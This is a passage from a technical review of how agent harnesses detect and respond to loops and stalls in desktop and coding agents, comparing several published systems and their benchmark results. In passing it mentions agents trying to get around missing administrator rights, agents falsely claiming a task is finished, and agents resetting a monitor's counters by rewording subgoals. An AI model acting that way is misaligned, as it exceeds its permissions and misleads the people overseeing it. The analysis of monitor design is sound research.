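| Ask a person | An administrator turns updates on | The person's time, and a pause until they answer |
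| Stop | The harness ends the run and reports a failure | A run that would have succeeded |

A model judge changes nothing by itself, so a harness can also consult it before sending any message, to filter out false alarms.

Requiring the agent to try another strategy can be a mistake even when the alarm is correct. An agent that is stalled because it lacks administrator rights may respond by trying to get around the restriction. A person could instead grant the rights or cancel the task. The experiments described below all ran without a person to ask, so they don't show how often asking would help.

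A stronger model can rescue some runs, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' tests of CURA. Shaikh and colleagues' platform sometimes gives a failing repair an extra round with a stronger model before giving up. But a stronger model can't give an agent permissions it lacks.

### How often the alarm has to be right

Whether a response is worth making depends on how many alarms are false. Let *q* be the share of alarms on runs that really are stuck, *b* the average benefit of the response on those runs, and *c* its average cost on healthy ones. The response pays off if

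*q* × *b* > (1 − *q*) × *c*.

*TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a very sensitive alarm, one triggered by any repeated error. Errors that differed only in numbers, memory addresses or file paths counted as the same. An error recurred in 45 of 60 runs of the coding agent Claude Code, but 36 of those 45 runs went on to succeed.

If the harness raised an alarm at the first repeated error, only 9 of the 45 alarms would be on runs that failed, so *q* = 0.2. To do more good than harm overall, a response would have to help a failing run more than four times as much as it harms a successful one. A short message might meet that standard. Stopping the run at every alarm would end nine failing runs early but lose 36 successful ones.

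Ending the failed runs at their first repeated error would have saved at most about a quarter of the total cost. Across all runs, about 51% of the cost came after the first repeated error, but more than half of that went to runs that succeeded.

### VLAA-GUI: change the action, then the strategy

Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, built a desktop agent called VLAA-GUI with a "loop breaker" that has three tiers:

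| Tier | What triggers it | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same action on the same target has no visible effect twice | Switch to another kind of action, such as a keyboard shortcut |
| 2 | The same screen appears three times without progress | Change its whole strategy, for example by editing a file with a program instead of using menus |
| 3 | A model judge reads the recent steps and returns "switch" | Choose an alternative to the repeated action, which the harness now forbids |

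Let *a*ₜ be the action at step *t* and *o*ₜ the screen just before it. The first two tiers rely on these counts:

*n*ᵃ = the number of steps *i* in {*t* − 1, *t*} for which *a*ᵢ = *a*ₜ and *o*ᵢ₊₁ ≈ *o*ᵢ

*n*ᵒ = the number of steps *i* in {*t* − 2, *t* − 1, *t*} for which *o*ᵢ ≈ *o*ₜ

Tier 1 applies when *n*ᵃ reaches 2, and tier 2 applies when *n*ᵒ reaches 3. Since *n*ᵒ covers only three screens, tier 2 requires all three to match. An agent that keeps opening and closing a message never produces three matching screens in a row, so only the judge can catch it.

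The first two tiers can also apply at the same time. If the agent clicks the grey switch twice, the screens before, between and after the clicks are all the same, which satisfies both conditions. The escalation is therefore less gradual than the numbering suggests. Tier 2 adds something when the agent tries different actions on a screen that doesn't change.

Han and colleagues put the rules for the first two tiers in the agent's own instructions, so the agent has to notice the repetition itself. Agents often fail to notice that an action had no effect, as the frozen runs in *MIRAGE-Bench* showed. The judge is a separate call to the same model. It runs after every action, and its instructions forbid it from recommending a specific next step.

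None of the three tiers ends the run. The agent may declare failure only if it has separate evidence that the task is impossible.

### What the loop breaker gained and cost

Han and colleagues ran VLAA-GUI with and without the loop breaker on 361 OSWorld tasks:

| Model | Step budget | Success with the loop breaker | Success without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 43.15% | 49.30% | −6.15 |
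| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 63.14% | 58.90% | +4.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 68.77% | 66.95% | +1.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 64.13% | 62.70% | +1.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 71.11% | 69.67% | +1.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 71.67% | 71.63% | +0.04 |

The loop breaker helped Gemini most with a 50-step budget, where Gemini completed about 15 more tasks. With a 15-step budget, it completed about 22 fewer. Han and colleagues explain that changing approach takes extra steps, which Gemini couldn't spare. A harness with a small step budget may therefore do better with a higher alarm limit or a milder response, but the researchers didn't vary the limits.

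Sonnet looped less often and gained less. With 100 steps, it had time to recover by itself. The difference of 0.04 points amounts to less than one task. The comparison has no error margins, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

With a budget of 100 steps, the loop breaker reduced the share of steps spent in detected loops from 4.9% to 2.8% for Gemini and from 3.2% to 2.1% for Sonnet. These relative reductions are large, but they free only one or two steps in every hundred. Loops still appeared in 16.2% of Gemini's failed tasks, down from 20.7%.

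The gains were larger on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 tasks on Windows. Gemini solved 52.6% of tasks without the loop breaker and 60.4% with it at 50 steps, and 55.8% and 61.0% at 100 steps. When Han and colleagues added the loop breaker to another desktop agent, CoAct-1, its success rate on 60 tasks rose from 65.1% to 66.1%, a difference of less than one task.

On the same 60 tasks, adding the loop breaker to a basic version of VLAA-GUI cut the average run from 16.8 actions to 14.3, but raised the average number of model calls from 28 to at least 42 because the judge checks the run after every action. Using a rule that needs little compute to decide when to call the judge would avoid many of these extra calls.

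### LocalLSTC: three stalls in a row end the run

In *LocalLSTC*, Li, Paik and Sui (2026) designed a harness for models small enough to run on a single workstation. At each step, the model names the subgoal it is working on and lists one or more actions. After a mouse or keyboard action, the harness waits for the screen to settle and compares it with how it looked before the action.

Three unchanged steps in a row under the same subgoal count as a stall. The harness then tells the model that it is making no progress. After three stalls in a row, the harness ends the run as a failure.

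Suppose the subgoal stays at "turn on automatic updates":

| Step | Action | Unchanged steps in a row | Stalls in a row | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click the switch | 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | Press the space bar | 2 | 0 | None |
| 3 | Click the label beside the switch | 3 | 1 | Report no progress |
| 4 | Double-click the switch | 4 | 2 | Report no progress |
| 5 | Press Enter | 5 | 3 | End the run |

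The run ends at the third stall. Every unchanged step from the third onwards counts as a stall, so this takes only five unchanged steps in a row. Any step that isn't a stall resets the stall count to zero. The model therefore gets only two more attempts after the first message.

The harness also skips a mouse or keyboard action if the model issues exactly the same one a third time in a row. It then records a stall and prompts the model to change its target, tool or approach. If an action keeps producing the same result, the harness skips it after three repetitions for shell commands and five for mouse or keyboard actions. A skipped action still uses up a step.

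When the model signals that it has finished, a separate check compares the claim with the screen and the record of the run. If the check rejects the claim, that counts as a stall too. Three rejected claims in a row end the run.

Steps that contain a shell command don't count as unchanged, because the command's output may show progress that the screen doesn't. The published rules list no such exception for waiting. If waits count as unchanged, an agent watching a ten-minute update would fail after five waits of up to 20 seconds each.

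### How much the stall rules contributed

Using the small model Qwen3.5-9B and a budget of 100 steps, LocalLSTC solved 47.6% of the 369 OSWorld tasks with its stall and loop rules and 45.1% without them. Adding the rules also increased the average run from 26.1 to 29.8 steps and from 252,000 to 285,000 tokens.

The difference of 2.5 points is about nine tasks, and it is hard to attribute to the stall rules. Switching them off also switched off the messages that help the model recover from errors. The full system's score also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points across two runs with a budget of 50 steps.

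The harness recorded a stall or repetition in only 4.5% of tasks. Those tasks scored 34.3% on average, so they contributed about 1.5 points (0.045 × 34.3) to the total. If the 4.5% includes every task in which the stall rules intervened, the rules can account for at most about 1.5 of the 2.5 points, even if all those tasks would have failed without them.

The rules also seem to miss most loops. Li, Paik and Sui had GPT-5.6-sol read the complete logs and label the problems remaining at the end of each run. It found an unresolved loop in 28.5% of tasks, more than six times the share in which the harness recorded a stall or repetition. The labels cover actions that were equivalent but not identical, which the harness's exact comparisons can miss.

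LocalLSTC had the highest share of unresolved loops among the five systems compared. The other four ranged from 11.7% to 27.4%. But it ended only 26.6% of its runs without good evidence of completion, compared with 47.2% to 64.8% for the others, and an agent that isn't allowed to quit early has more time to get stuck.

The five-step limit could also stop runs that would have recovered. About 27% of LocalLSTC's runs ended at the three-stall limit or the step budget. The published figure combines the two, so it doesn't show how many runs the stall limit ended or how many of those might have succeeded.

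### What should reset the count

A monitor that responds more strongly to each alarm and never resets its alarm count will eventually stop a healthy agent. Suppose an agent formatting a long table triggers a false alarm every thirty steps. It will receive a warning, then an order to change its strategy, and finally a forced stop.

The opposite fault is a count that resets too easily. In LocalLSTC, the harness resets its counts of unchanged steps and stalls whenever the model names a new subgoal. It compares subgoals as text, ignoring only differences in spacing, so if the model changes "turn on automatic updates" to "enable automatic updates", both counts return to zero even though the switch is still off.

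This reset violates the first condition for an independent signal, because the agent writes the value that the harness reads. The agent can cause this reset without intending to evade the monitor, since models often rephrase their plans.

VLAA-GUI's counts depend on actions and screens, so rewording doesn't change them. But any different screen resets the count of matching screens, so a stalled agent can reset it by opening a menu.

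A safer design would track the number of unchanged steps separately from the level of response. The step count can reset whenever the fingerprint changes, to give an agent that has changed something a little more time. The response level should go back down only after the monitor confirms progress, such as a new passing test or a correct value in the database. An agent that opens a menu after a warning would then avoid an immediate second alarm, but the next alarm would still bring a stronger response.

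When a task has no milestones, the monitor needs another way to protect healthy agents. It can lower the response level after a long stretch without an alarm. It can also limit the number of interventions; Kumar and colleagues allowed two per run.

### Small models often ignore a warning

The simplest response is to send the agent a message, but the agent has to understand it and act on it. *CANDID* tested such messages with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that can run on one graphics card. When a judge found that the agent was stuck, the harness added a warning to the agent's next instructions that described the loop, listed actions to avoid and required a different approach.

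The agent repeated exactly the same action after 61.5% of the warnings, and 92.8% of the warned runs failed. In one case the agent kept trying to turn on a switch, and the warning told it to try again. The judge was the same small model, so some warnings were as unhelpful as the actions that prompted them.

Despite the 92.8%, adding the warnings raised average success across all OSWorld tasks from 35.3% to 37.0%. The warnings went to runs that were already in trouble, and the agent failed about 65% of all its runs even without them.

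The researchers then tried a method that doesn't depend on the agent following advice. Once the rules and the model agree that the run is stuck, the harness takes these steps:

1. It asks the model for four possible next actions, with a setting that makes its output more varied.
2. It removes invalid actions, claims of completion and anything that matches the loop.
3. It carries out the remaining action, or asks the model to choose if several remain.
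4. If none remains, it carries out the original action.

This works only if the model can generate a different action. The four candidate actions were all different in 47.7% of cases and all identical in 8.4%. But in 84% of cases all four were the same type of action, such as clicks in different places, so the method rarely produces a change of strategy.

*CANDID* also includes a stricter completion check. When the agent claims to have finished, the harness asks for four more suggestions and accepts the claim only if they all agree. The researchers chose which of the two methods each model would use from measurements taken before the main test. Average success over five repetitions was:

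| Model | Methods used | 50 steps, before and after | 100 steps, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Loop recovery | 32.8% to 34.8% | 33.4% to 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Loop recovery and completion check | 35.3% to 38.8% | 35.4% to 39.7% |
| OpenCUA-7B | Completion check | 27.2% to 31.1% | 26.1% to 30.6% |

The gains ranged from 2.0 to 4.5 points, but the largest gain came from the model that used only the completion check. Loop recovery by itself added about 2 points for the smallest Qwen model.

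For Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the fairest comparison is between the two new methods together and written warnings about both loops and completion claims. At 50 steps, the success rate was 38.8% with the new methods and 35.8% with the warnings, so choosing among fresh actions seems better than a warning for this model. However, in a separate analysis of 192 tasks that triggered loop recovery, most still failed (158, or 82%).

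Breaking a loop can also just change how a run fails. With loop recovery alone, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B looped less but more often claimed to have finished before it had. The completion check reduced those claims, but more runs then used up their step budget. The two methods worked best together.

### What false alarms cost small models

In the same experiments, lowering the limit from three similar actions to two caused enough unnecessary interventions to erase most of the gain. Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate fell from 34.8% to 33.0%, almost the same as with no intervention. Raising the limit to four or five made little difference.

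When the harness sampled several actions at every step instead of only after an alarm, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's success rate fell from 35.3% to 23.5%, and the average run grew from 26 to 37 steps. Giving advice at every step lowered the success rate less, to 33.3% in a single test.

The alarm kept the extra work modest. The full method increased the average time per task by 10% and the amount of text the model read by 19%, although the average run became slightly shorter.

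### TokenEconomizer: a rule, a judge, then one warning

TokenEconomizer, a system by Li, Xu and colleagues, is meant to reduce the cost of commercial coding agents. Its loop guard leaves most runs alone and calls a judge only when a simple rule flags something suspicious.

The guard first estimates how long a successful run normally takes in the same code repository. It takes the 90th percentile of the number of turns in earlier successful runs and adds 25%:

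*B* = 1.25 × *Q*₉₀.

For example, if 90% of successful runs took no more than 40 turns, *B* would be 50. Exceeding *B* can trigger a call to the judge, as can repeated errors or a large number of errors, but it doesn't end the run.

The judge receives the last 24 actions, the error messages and running totals, such as the number of edits and test runs. It doesn't receive the task or the contents of the files. If it is at least 70% confident that the agent is stuck, the guard sends the agent a message that describes the loop and suggests a different kind of next step. If the problem continues and the judge again finds the agent stuck, the guard ends the run.

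When the judge decides that the agent is making progress, the monitor waits longer before calling the judge again. The interval starts at five turns and can grow to twenty, so a long, healthy run isn't judged every few turns. A warning does not reset the count of turns toward the agent's limit.

The guard can also stop a run without the judge's approval, but only after 2.5 × *B* turns and only if all three conditions are met. The agent must have edited one file at least four times or edited at least three different files. It must have produced at least six errors, and at least 20% of its failing outputs must repeat an earlier error.

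In one run, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 edited the same file eleven times without running a test, and the same error occurred three times. Each successful edit would have changed a fingerprint of the files, so a rule based on unchanged files would not have triggered. After the guard's message, the agent ran the tests and finished in 31 turns, compared with 42 without the guard. In another run, the agent failed the task both with and without the guard, but the guard stopped it after 25 turns instead of 32.

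These are selected examples. The full test covered 277 coding tasks, with three repetitions:

| Model in Claude Code | Change in cost | Success without the guard | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | −7.1% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | −5.4% | 74.0% | 72.6% |

The savings already account for the cost of the judge. The effect on success is unclear, because one model gained 1.5 points and the other lost 1.4. For comparison, removing the descriptions of tools that the agent was unlikely to need saved 13% to 18%. Loops were a smaller source of waste for these agents than unneeded tool descriptions.

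The guard warned the agent in about one task in ten and stopped fewer than one in twenty. These low rates probably explain both the small savings and the small effect on success. Stopping runs does much more harm when the alarm flags many healthy ones, as Kumar and colleagues calculated for CURA.

The length estimate depends on knowing which earlier runs succeeded. In the experiment, the benchmark's tests showed this. A company would need a similar check, because an agent's false claims of success would distort the estimate.

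### When stall responses come with other changes

Harnesses often add several improvements at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the response to a stall helped. *Same Model, Different Harness* compared two versions of a coding harness using the same models and tasks. The new version told the agent to change its approach when the detector found repeated or stalled work. It also shortened old tool results as the model's context window filled up and corrected some common problems with commands.

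On 169 coding tasks with a small context window of 20,480 tokens, the number solved rose from 43 to 72, and the average share of required tests that the agent repaired rose from 28% to 49%. On 316 harder tasks with a larger window, the number solved rose from 31 to 72.

The old version ended a run as soon as the conversation filled the context window, even if the agent was still making progress. Shortening old results removed much of this problem, so part of the gain is probably unrelated to stalls. The experiment compared only the complete packages, so it can't separate the effects of their parts.

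With a very large window of 262,144 tokens, the two versions solved similar numbers of tasks on both of these benchmarks, although the new version still responded to stalls. This suggests that the shortening produced most of the gain, but the stall responses could also explain it if agents stall more often when the window is small. Testing a third version with the stall responses but without the shortening would show how much the responses add.
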